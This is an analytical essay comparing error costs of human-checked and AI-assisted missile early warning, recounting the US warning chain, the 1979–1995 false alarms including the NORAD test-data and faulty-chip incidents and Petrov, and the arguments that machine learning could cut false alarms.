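# Comparing the error costs of AI and semi-automated systems in missile early warning

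## How missile warning works and what counts as an error

Missile early warning means detecting a missile attack in flight, soon enough for a government to act before the missiles land. Satellites detect the rockets' heat, radars track the missiles, computers combine the signals, and officers judge what the result means. The United States has kept this watch continuously since 1966 inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, according to *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony* (Shafran, 2026).

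In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) trace US automation back to the late 1950s and the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a computer network that matched up radar tracks of incoming bombers and directed fighters and missiles towards them. They describe it as artificial intelligence by the standards of the 1950s. The Soviet Union also studied or used automation for early warning from early in the nuclear age.

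A warning system can report an attack that is not happening or fail to report one that is. At worst, a false alarm leads a government to launch nuclear weapons when it is not under attack, and a missed attack destroys its forces on the ground. The United States and other nuclear powers are now considering machine learning for parts of missile warning, and people disagree about whether it would make these errors more or less frequent. Much of that disagreement depends on which part of the warning chain they have in mind.

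### From launch to conference

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives the clearest public description of the US missile warning chain. Hart and Goldwater wrote it for the Senate after two false alarms in June 1980. Much of the equipment has changed since, but its outline of the chain is still largely accurate.

Satellites are the first to detect a missile launch. Their infrared sensors can pick out the heat of a missile's booster against the Earth from about 22,000 miles up, according to The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space*. A satellite at that height stays over one spot, so a few of them can watch the whole planet. The first generation, the Defense Support Program, dated from 1970, and the Space Force retired its last two satellites in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force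 Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Its successor is the Space Based Infrared System, or SBIRS. Each SBIRS satellite that stays over one spot has two sensors, one that scans the Earth continuously for strategic warning and one that dwells on chosen areas, according to the U.S. Space Force's official fact sheet, *Space Based Infrared System*. These satellites do some signal processing on board and send down the events they detect along with the raw data.

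On the ground, computers turn the data into reports of events. Warning officers at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado then analyse the tracks and report them within seconds of a launch beginning, according to *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026).

Radar picks up the missile some minutes later. An infrared sensor detects a burning motor, while a radar tracks a solid object through space. The requirement that both detect the attack is called the two-sensor check, or officially "dual phenomenology". It is useful because the two sensors rely on different physics, so sun glare that causes a false infrared detection should give a radar nothing to track.

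Checking a warning against a second sensor takes time. Hart and Goldwater put the flight of an intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes. They gave no figure for a missile fired from a submarine, saying only that its flight would take less time than that and could be short. Coastal radars should pick up a submarine's missile within minutes of launch, and the northern radars should pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. But submarine missiles could also destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the whole system might work only briefly, which makes waiting for the second sensor most dangerous in this case.

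In 1980 the information went to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command; Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and coastal radars sent data directly to all four, while data from the other sensors passed through NORAD first. Officers could therefore compare data straight from the sensors with the output of NORAD's computers, which helped them dismiss the June alarms.

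Much of the information still comes together at Cheyenne Mountain. The Systems Center there does the first correlation of data from space and ground sensors, and its staff maintain the network and relay the data without making decisions on it, according to Willoughby in *Cheyenne Mountain Systems Center*. US and Canadian personnel in the mountain's Missile Warning Center work around the clock to combine the data into warnings, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Missile Warning Center Fact Sheet* (2022).

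If the data show a possible threat or are ambiguous, the command posts begin a series of calls. The first, the missile display conference, connects the duty officers and ends when the NORAD commander judges whether the data indicate a threat to North America. If he thinks a threat is possible, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to work out the nature of the threat and order first steps to protect the forces. If the threat persists, the missile attack conference brings in all the senior personnel, including the president. An error that reaches this stage could contribute to a decision to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles before any enemy warhead has landed.

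The names of the calls have since changed. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the missile warning rules that US Strategic Command issued in 2011. Those rules mention "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences, which look like successors to the first two calls. Later rules may have replaced the 2011 ones. The 1980 names are still more useful, because Hart and Goldwater recorded who joined each call and why.

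### What "semi-automated" means

The standard explanation of why computers play so large a part in missile warning comes from *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a memo that US defense secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter days after the June 1980 alarms. Brown argued that missiles fly so fast that only a "semi automated" system can gather data from many sensors, display it and get it to the national leadership while there is still time to decide. He conceded that the automated parts might occasionally produce ambiguous or misleading indications. The Pentagon had therefore made human safeguards an integral part of the system, and he was confident that these would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause.

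There is some reason to doubt that last claim. Brown was recommending points for the administration to make when people asked about the alarms. He gave no estimate of how often people miss a machine's mistakes, and the recent evidence was a handful of alarms that people had caught. Hart and Goldwater drew a weaker conclusion from the same events, that false alerts would happen again and the country would have to rely on the crews' collective judgment. They also worried about the opposite error, asking whether crews who had been good at recognising bad data could have dealt with a real attack that arrived just after it.

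Brown's memo also shows why a false alarm can trigger action before anyone has finished assessing it. Bombers no longer flew on constant airborne alert, so their crews had to get ready on any warning, however unlikely it looked in retrospect. A display error could lead crews to start their engines within two minutes.

The division of labour is much the same today. The U.S. Space Force's *Upgraded Early Warning Radars*, a fact sheet current as of October 2020, still describes the radars as "semi-automatic". Their computers steer the beam, tell one type of object from another and calculate launch and impact points. Trained staff monitor the system, set priorities and act as a final check on whether a warning is valid. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, likewise says that in warning systems generally, the technology detects and tracks while human operators interpret.

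Passing the message on is also partly automatic. After a spurious attack warning in November 1979, a memo to the president, *False Alarm*, explained that the computers had transmitted it to command centres in three countries because engineers had designed them to. But in the regional part of the system, which warns troops abroad, Strategic Command's 2011 rules require an operator to take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one.

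Machines are taking on more of the work, though not evenly. Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* describes FORGE, the new ground system for the satellites, as meant to gather and fuse data from every available source. But a military news profile from DVIDS, *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, credits one operator with beating the system every time at a key automated task and with improving the speed and accuracy of missile reports. The profile is thin evidence because it was written to praise the operator and omits which task this was and how many trials there were. It does suggest that people still do some of the reporting alongside the automation, rather than only approving its output.

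### Two things called AI

People use "AI" for two quite different additions to this chain.

One is a narrow classifier, a model trained to sort sensor signals into a few categories. Space Systems Command, which develops and buys the Space Force's equipment, describes one such proposal. The model learns from logs of past operations, examines dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and filters out false events before they reach an operator. Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, has built similar software. John Stengel, a director at the company, told C4ISRNET that operators need the help because better space sensors are more sensitive and therefore produce more false tracks.

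The other is a general model, which takes in many kinds of sources and produces a summary or a judgment, such as a language model that reads intelligence reports and drafts an assessment. The closest public example is a request that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit issued in September 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes software that would fuse live video, satellite imagery, radar, sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports into alerts with a confidence score, preferably within two seconds of the data arriving. Weighing written intelligence alongside radar data is a different task from sorting hot spots. An analyst might approve each step, supervise, or be absent from an automated workflow. As reported, the request doesn't specify the type of model, and it covers space and missile threats broadly rather than nuclear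 warning in particular.

They would also be used at different points in the warning process. A classifier belongs near the start, between the satellite data and the warning officer's screen, or inside a radar's software for telling objects apart. According to Agahi, a narrow model there could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and spot readings that point to a faulty sensor. A general model would fit better in the Missile Warning Center or a command post, where it might summarise the evidence for a display conference or estimate the chance of an attack for a threat assessment conference.

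A system's position in the warning process affects who can correct its mistakes. If a classifier wrongly discards a track, no person sees it, and recovery depends on another sensor, probably a radar some minutes later. If a general model wrongly labels an attack as real during a threat assessment conference, people see the mistake, but it reaches them as a conclusion, late in the process and under great pressure.

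### False alarms, missed attacks and the threshold

A false alarm is an indication of attack when there is none. A missed attack is an attack that the system fails to report. A late warning is a true report that arrives too late to act on, so for practical purposes it counts as a missed attack. The threshold is the strength of evidence at which a system reports or a person acts.

Strategic Command defines these terms in its own way for the regional warning system. According to Hayes, a "false report" is a released report of a missile event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release, and a missed missile event counts as "mission failure". Strategic Command's rules divide warning into detection (finding an event against background noise such as aurora or solar glare), discrimination (deciding whether it threatens anyone) and notification (telling the command centres). Each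 has a rate of anomalous reports. The rules state that the relation between that rate and performance can be adjusted, but that the possibility of such reports "can never be eliminated".

An invented example shows the effect of adjusting a detector's threshold. Suppose the detector gives every infrared event a score and reports those that score above a threshold t. Harmless events score 0 on average and real launches score 2, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the detector raises a false alarm on a share 1 − Φ(t) of harmless events and misses a share Φ(t − 2) of launches.

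| Detector | Threshold | False alarms per 1,000 harmless events | Misses per 100 launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 159 | 16 |
| Original | 2 | 23 | 50 |
| Better (launches average 4) | 2 | 23 | 2 |
| Two originals, both must report | 1 each | 25 | 29 |

Raising the original detector's threshold from 1 to 2 removes most of the false alarms but leaves half of all launches unreported. No choice of threshold avoids this trade-off, because the two curves overlap. The better detector separates the curves more and makes fewer errors of both kinds than the original does at threshold 1. So if a new system has cut false alarms, we also need to know whether it misses more launches. Stengel's stated aim for the Northrop software is that no real missile is misclassified. That would require a better detector, because a stricter threshold alone increases misses.

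The last row is a crude model of the two-sensor check. It produces almost as few false alarms as the strict single detector, with far fewer misses. This works only if the two sensors err independently, which is why they rely on different physics.

Setting the threshold is a policy choice, and the United States sets it differently for different users. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, commanders have adopted what the 2011 rules call "assured" warning, meaning they want reports as fast as possible and accept more false ones. For an attack on North America, the rules require warning that is both timely and unambiguous. Some of the same satellites serve both purposes. Hayes thinks the insistence on unambiguous information borders on the delusional, since information is normally degraded. He has a point, at least about the early minutes. Waiting for more data is one way to improve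 detection, but each minute of waiting makes some otherwise correct warnings too late.

Some false alarms have nothing to do with a threshold. Hart and Goldwater separated false alarms in which a sensor picked up something physical from those in which a computer or communications device generated false information on its own. When a failed chip writes missile counts into a message, or an exercise tape runs on a live system, the false attack may look as clear as a real one. A classifier trained to tell glare from rocket plumes would not catch such an error, but a program that compared the sensor feeds with the processed messages might well do so.

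### The same words at different stages

"False alarm rate" can refer to any point in the chain from the sensor to the president. Space Systems Command counts more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Those are tracks, most of which never reach anyone outside the operations floor. The numbers fall sharply further along the chain. In 1979 and 1980 there were thousands of missile display conferences, most of them routine, four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference.

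The meaning of "real" also changes from one stage to the next. For the satellite operators, a foreign test launch is a real event and reporting it is a success. If a later conference mistook the same launch for an attack on the United States, that would be a false alarm at the conference stage. Counts of real launches are also hard to reconcile. The Space Systems Command figures work out to about five real events a month, whereas Hayes cites between six and 20 missiles in one quiet shift at Buckley. The two figures almost certainly measure different things.

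The ratio of false alarms to real events is also a flawed measure of a detector because it depends on the number of launches. In a month of heavy missile warfare, the ratio would improve sharply even if the software stayed the same. The share of harmless events that trigger a report is a steadier measure, provided everyone agrees on what counts as an event.

A fair comparison between an AI system and the present one must therefore count both kinds of error at the same stage of the warning process. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reports an expected 80% cut in false tracks from the geostationary satellites. If warning officers already dismiss nearly all of those tracks within seconds, the cut would save them a great deal of work but might prevent very few conferences, or none.

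## The false-alarm record of the existing systems

Hart and Goldwater's Senate report gives the fullest public count of false alarms at the conference stage. The count covers only the eighteen months from January 1979 to June 1980, but it is the closest thing to a baseline that an AI system would have to improve on.

| Type of call | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
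| Missile display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Few of the routine conferences were alarms in the ordinary sense. Each followed either a sensor's detection of something physical or a change to a sensor's position or settings that might produce odd data. Only 147 conferences, about eight a month, concerned a possible attack on North America, and roughly one in 37 of those led to a threat assessment conference.

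Not all of the 147 were machine errors. Brown told President Carter in June 1980 that the Soviets conducted about 50 to 60 test launches a year, and that duty officers quickly dismissed them in conference because the tracks generally pointed in harmless directions. If most of those launches each led to a conference, they would account for more than half of the 78 threat conferences in 1979. This is only a guess, because the Senate report does not break down the conferences by cause.

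The table also leaves out most errors that began inside the equipment. NORAD's spokesmen thought such errors might happen two or three times a year, but NORAD kept no record of them before June 1980. The baseline for this kind of error, which caused some of the most serious alarms, is therefore an estimate from memory.

Writers on accidental nuclear war also quote a longer series, in which conferences on possible threats rise from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, and a total of 20,784 "false indications" for 1977 to 1984. Both are less well sourced than the Senate figures. The total averages about 2,600 a year, which is in the range of the Senate's counts of routine display conferences and far above its counts of possible threats. It is almost certainly a sum of routine conferences, and it is wrong to read it as 20,784 computer reports of a nuclear attack.

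The rise from 43 to 255 conferences can be explained without a failing system. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, gave three reasons for it. More sensitive sensors had come into service and needed constant calibration and testing, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a display conference. The number of conferences therefore depends on the rules for calling them as well as on the quality of the sensors.

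The number of false alarms depends on how the term is defined. Marsh criticised Sennott and Crissey, who modelled accidental war, for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, when NORAD used a different definition. Her own figure for NORAD was six false alarms in total from 1978 to 1980.

Other discrepancies are smaller. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* counts 148 threat conferences and five threat assessment conferences, one more of each than the senators did. It may have counted the alarm of 6 June 1980 as a threat assessment conference, although according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers contained that alarm below that level.

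### The main incidents

Most of what people know about missile warning failures comes from seven false alarms. In at least five, officers discovered the error by checking the alarm against another source that did not have the same fault.

| Date | Cause | How far it went | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | Uncertain, perhaps a falling rocket body | Threat assessment conference | No second radar saw it, and the predicted impact time was passing |
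| 9 November 1979 | Test data on the live display | Threat assessment conference; fighters and a command aircraft took off | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
| 15 March 1980 | Soviet training launches | Threat assessment conference | Predicted landing points in Kamchatka |
| 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip | Threat assessment conference; bomber crews started engines | No sensor detections, and inconsistent numbers |
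| 6 June 1980 | The same chip | Missile display conference; bomber crews started engines | No sensor detections |
| 26 September 1983 | Soviet software misread a satellite signal | Probably the General Staff's command post | No missile visible in the satellite's picture |
| 25 January 1995 | Norwegian research rocket | A command centre in Moscow, perhaps the president | Unclear |

### Real objects that looked like an attack

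Sensors have been picking up harmless objects since the system began. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes how a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon in October 1960 and generated a report of a missile attack. Officers soon recognised the report as false. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* describes a fire at a broken gas pipeline that observers mistook for a laser attack on a satellite's infrared sensor.

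The alarm of 3 October 1979 shows how little time a false alarm can leave for a decision. Odom (1979) described it a few hours later in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, addressed to his superior Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. At 4 a.m. one of three radars on the West Coast had indicated, "with high confidence", that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules required the duty officer at the Pentagon to bring Brzezinski and Brown into the call. He considered it but held off, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Odom found it chilling to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He wrote that he could have put Carter on the line at once, but the data were too uncertain for anyone to make a confident decision.

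Odom also mentioned an alarm from a few weeks earlier, when a radar in North Dakota had reported a track with "high confidence". The radar had detected a real object, but it was a decaying space object. A confidence label can be accurate about a detection and still mislead anyone who takes it as confidence that an attack is under way.

Nobody seems to have established what the Oregon radar detected. Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to a rocket body in low orbit that was close to falling back to Earth. But two days after the event, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a decaying object seem less likely, and that the radar's software should have distinguished such an object from a missile. He thought the cause might never be certain. The senators may have drawn on a later inquiry, or they may have accepted the most likely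 explanation.

The alarm of 15 March 1980 came from real missiles, which the Soviet Union had launched from the Kuril Islands for training. Such launches were not unusual, but the warning computers drew an unusual "fan", or area of possible threat, for one of the missiles. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded that the fan took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers called a threat assessment conference and ended it five minutes later, after determining that the missiles would come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then SAC had changed its readiness and the president's emergency command aircraft had begun to roll. Odom thought the officers might have avoided the conference but were prudent to call it. He mentioned two missiles, perhaps because only two tracks came up in the conference, while Hart and Goldwater counted four.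 He dated the call to the evening of 14 March, Washington time, which would already have been 15 March by Greenwich time.

### Test data on a live system

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet attack, and the staff could not immediately tell that it was false. According to Brown's explanation to Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a test scenario had got into the live warning display, and the system had passed it on to the other command posts. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that it did not match the data they were getting directly from the sensors. The NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine missiles in flight, but the radars and satellites were working and had detected none. The threat assessment conference judged the attack false in under six minutes.

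NORAD had meanwhile launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him. Brown conceded that these launches exposed procedural mistakes. He also told Carter that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

Many later accounts contradict Brown on that. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes that bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he wrote his top secret account within two weeks of the event, for a reader who could check it, so it is better evidence than a retelling decades later. The detail about bomber crews may come from June 1980, when crews did start their engines.

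The cause is less certain than the popular account suggests. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* both give the popular account, that someone loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* attributes the alarm to a test disk. The National Security Archive calls the tape story a distortion. By its account, NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the regular warning display. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, told the Air Force's chief of staff that four months of tests had failed to replicate the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

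Brown had assured Carter in November that a new rule had eliminated any chance of a repeat, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. He gave this assurance before anyone knew how the fault had happened, and three months later the final test failed to reproduce it. The rule was sensible, and a separate test centre outside the mountain later gave firmer protection.

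Soviet systems also raised false alarms from training and calibration data at almost the same time. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how the commander of a radar site in the Far East showed off the system to a visiting high-ranking party official on 13 January 1978. The commander ran its combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data depicted a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. Officers called it off about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles would have landed. In March 1979 a Soviet system processed the trajectory of a US missile, which crews used for calibration, as though it were real. Neither alarm led anyone to begin the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

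These cases fall under both test data and human error. People have to test a warning system with realistic simulated attacks, and the more realistic the simulation, the harder it is to recognise as a simulation if it leaks into the live system.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC's headquarters showed two incoming missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, 200 according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines and telephoned NORAD, whose screens showed no missiles.

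Six minutes into the alarm, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display began to show 200. Shortly after the Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference, the display listed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater recorded three signs that gave the error away:

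- None of the sensors had detected a missile.
- The numbers on the display did not follow any sequence that a real launch would produce.
- Different command posts were receiving significantly different indications.

The duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This was reasonable, but it led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, as it normally would for such a conference. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. It is one of the four threat assessment conferences in the record, although by the time it began the officers involved already believed the alarm was false.

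A smaller version of the same fault had appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. After 3 June NORAD changed its software to catch any repeat, then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the source. On 6 June the fault came back and the new software failed to stop it. SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD reported at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and the response ended with a display conference.

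Investigators traced the fault to a chip in a communications device that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to check that its lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. The failing chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their information by another route and stayed correct, so its staff could not see the false numbers going to the other command posts.

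The chip cost 46 cents. According to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Four analyses ruled out tarnish as the cause, but one of them, by Ford Aerospace, concluded that the chip was responsible.

The repairs dealt with the design as well as the failed part. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software while engineers worked on the main one. They added error checks on outgoing messages, gave NORAD a display of what it was transmitting, and removed the fields for missile numbers from the line-check message. Special voice circuits between the command posts now stayed open so that officers could quickly identify a false display.

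SAC also changed its rules. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a military talking paper written that month, SAC would now wait until NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or data directly from the sensors supported it. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, judged that the technical changes should prevent another alarm like those in June.

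The most famous story from this period probably also dates from June 1980. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November 1979, and Gates blamed exercise tapes. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits better with both the hour and the repeated 2s. If the story is accurate, the alarm came within about a minute of reaching the president even though the command posts had doubted it almost from the start, which the formal list of conferences does not show.

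### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer signalled that satellites had detected a missile launch from the United States, and then several more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. In the standard account, he prevented a nuclear war. Podvig agrees that Petrov was right but thinks this account exaggerates the danger.

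The satellite system had entered formal service only nine months earlier. Its computers assessed the data automatically, but operators could also look at the picture from the sensors. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but they saw no missile in the picture. Petrov also reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the system was new and known to give false alarms. An official commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the system mistook reflected sunlight for the flames of a handful of missiles.

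According to Podvig's reconstruction, the computer sent the alarm automatically to the headquarters of the early-warning army, and it appears to have reached the General Staff, where such alarms arrived with some regularity. Petrov reported his assessment up the same chain. It helped, but Podvig thinks the higher command centres would probably have recognised the error without it. His reconstruction is hard to reconcile with versions in which Petrov saved the world by keeping quiet. The Canadian Pugwash Group, for example, says he decided on his own initiative not to report the warning.

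Even if Soviet leaders had believed the alarm, procedure did not call for an immediate launch. They could have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order later. They would then normally have waited for confirmation, typically nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Launch policy of this kind affects how close any of these incidents came to war, but how much it limits the harm from a false alarm is a large, separate question.

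Podvig's account of the automatic transmission seems as solid as anything in this record. His view of what the General Staff would have done is less certain. He relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and because that record is thin, the lack of evidence that anyone considered acting on the alarm is only modestly reassuring.

His account of the 1995 incident does more to undermine the popular story. On 25 January, Norway launched a Black Brant XII research rocket to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the site, and it crossed the view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula. By all indications the system generated an alarm, and word of the launch reached some command centre in Moscow. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators.

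The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that connects the president to the military command, to confer about the rocket. Podvig doubts that he did. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that the terminals were active that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Even if the leaders had conferred, they could have issued only the preliminary command, and no account claims that they did. PBS's description of Russia as "poised, for a few moments at least" to launch a full-scale attack goes well beyond this evidence.

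Podvig also describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet rocket forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the order as a mistake. The exception, a division headquarters, put its unit on alert. The order was not a missile warning, and one event can't establish how often people catch a machine's error, but it shows that a check can fail somewhere even when nearly everyone performs it correctly.

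### Whether the system worked

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people had correctly judged the false information from the machines and prevented any irrevocable reaction. The senators rejected any suggestion that the United States had come close to nuclear war. Defenders of the system still rely on their report. An opinion piece in Warrior Maven calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated and points out that no missile attack conference has ever taken place.

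Brown was confident that the safeguards would hold, but in the Department of Defense memo he told Carter privately that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he considered the situation very serious. He was also determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real warning. He wanted the repairs done "with a minimum of publicity".

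Critics have stressed how much the outcome of a false alert depended on circumstances. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officers might have launched the bombers, or worse, if a false alert had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a dangerous point in relations with Moscow. He also thinks the Pentagon blamed cheap chips and careless individuals to avoid admitting that it had designed parts of the system badly. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said after the November 1979 false alert that he was disturbed by "complacency" about such alerts.

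The senators' verdict is also weak because Hart and Goldwater judged only the American side of the system and left out the Soviet reaction. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether a US alert might set off a Soviet one, an unnamed defence official could only hope that the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones. The Crimson article also raises the possibility that mistaken US preparations could provoke a real attack.

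The senators have the stronger argument about June 1980 itself. Several independent signs pointed to an error, officers noticed them quickly, and a launch order was many steps away. But it is much harder to conclude from this that the uncaught share, the fraction of false alarms that later checks fail to recognise in time, is low. If each threat assessment conference had a 50% chance of wrongly escalating, four in a row would still end correctly about 6% of the time, so four successes can't rule out even a rate that high with much confidence. Counting all 147 conferences on possible threats gives a tighter limit. If the uncaught share were 2%, a perfect run of 147 would occur only about 5% of the time. But this calculation treats the cases as equally hard and independent of one another, and most of them were probably easy.

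The well-documented false alarms all took place in peacetime. Union of Concerned Scientists writers say low tension made officers sceptical of the November 1979 alarm from the start. Podvig similarly writes that Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, and so felt able to dismiss alarms that came without one. That expectation helped in all these cases, but in a real crisis it would make officers more likely to believe a false alarm.

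### What the public record leaves out

Little public information exists about US warning failures after the mid-1980s, and no yearly count of US warning conferences after 1984 appears to be public. In September 1985 congressional auditors testified that the warning system still used incompatible computers and that its central command centre would not have an uninterruptible power supply until that November (GAO, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, 1985). Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of US nuclear policy, wrote in the early 1990s that failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. The US nuclear incidents that have since drawn most attention involved mishandled weapons, such as the nuclear-armed cruise missiles that the Air Force accidentally moved between bases in 2007.

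There was never a count of false alarms on the Soviet and Russian side. Podvig writes that almost no documentary evidence about accidents exists, though he is fairly confident that the most serious ones have become known. He adds that secrecy between parts of a nuclear establishment can keep its own members from learning from past errors.

The lack of public reports does not show that false alarms have become rare. The alarm of 28 May 1980 stayed out of public view for more than thirty years, even though the same fault made headlines a week later. Hart and Goldwater gave the public a one-line explanation of the Oregon radar alarm in 1980, and the government did not declassify Odom's doubts about it until 2013. Nor does the lack of reports show that there has been a string of hidden near misses. Engineers removed the specific faults of 1979 and 1980, and both the satellites and the computers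 have changed since.

The best public figures for a comparison with AI describe equipment no longer in use, while the recent ones count tracks at the sensor stage. Nobody outside the government can work out how many display conferences a given cut in false tracks would have prevented last year, or how many of the remaining conferences came from faults that would never reach a track-sorting model. NORAD presumably has the numbers. In 1980, during the Cold War, two senators published the figures for their period little more than four months after the June alarms.

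## The case that AI would reduce false alarms

Most recorded false alarms ended when someone checked them against another source of information. Software can make such checks very quickly. If it made them well, fewer errors would reach a conference, and officers would have more time to examine the ones that did.

Hruby and Miller set out this view in detail in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. They write that a well-trained system "could be better and faster than people" at telling incoming missiles from other objects or noise. They think adding AI to today's satellites and radars would probably be stabilising if governments managed the risks. Most of the uses they describe are hypothetical.

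In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe a school of "nuclear automation optimists", who argue that more accurate warning would reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Few of these optimists hold their view without reservations. Schwartz and Horowitz cite some of the same works for both the optimistic and the pessimistic case, and they note that nearly all scholars see substantial risk in removing people from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

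Both sides cite *A Stable Nuclear Future?* by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), which argues that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis. It points to airliners and nuclear power plants, where automation has improved safety. But it generally uses "automation" to mean programs that follow rules written by people, so these examples are weak evidence about trained models. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues considered machine learning too immature to work without human control on tasks this dangerous.

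US officials make a more practical case. Anita McCorvey led the Space Force team that proposed the track-sorting software Northrop Grumman has since developed. She wants to reduce what operators must read and evaluate until "all they have to do is make the final decision". General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, went further in testimony to Congress in 2020. According to Hruby and Miller, he wanted people to supervise nuclear missile detection rather than make each decision themselves, because machines are faster.

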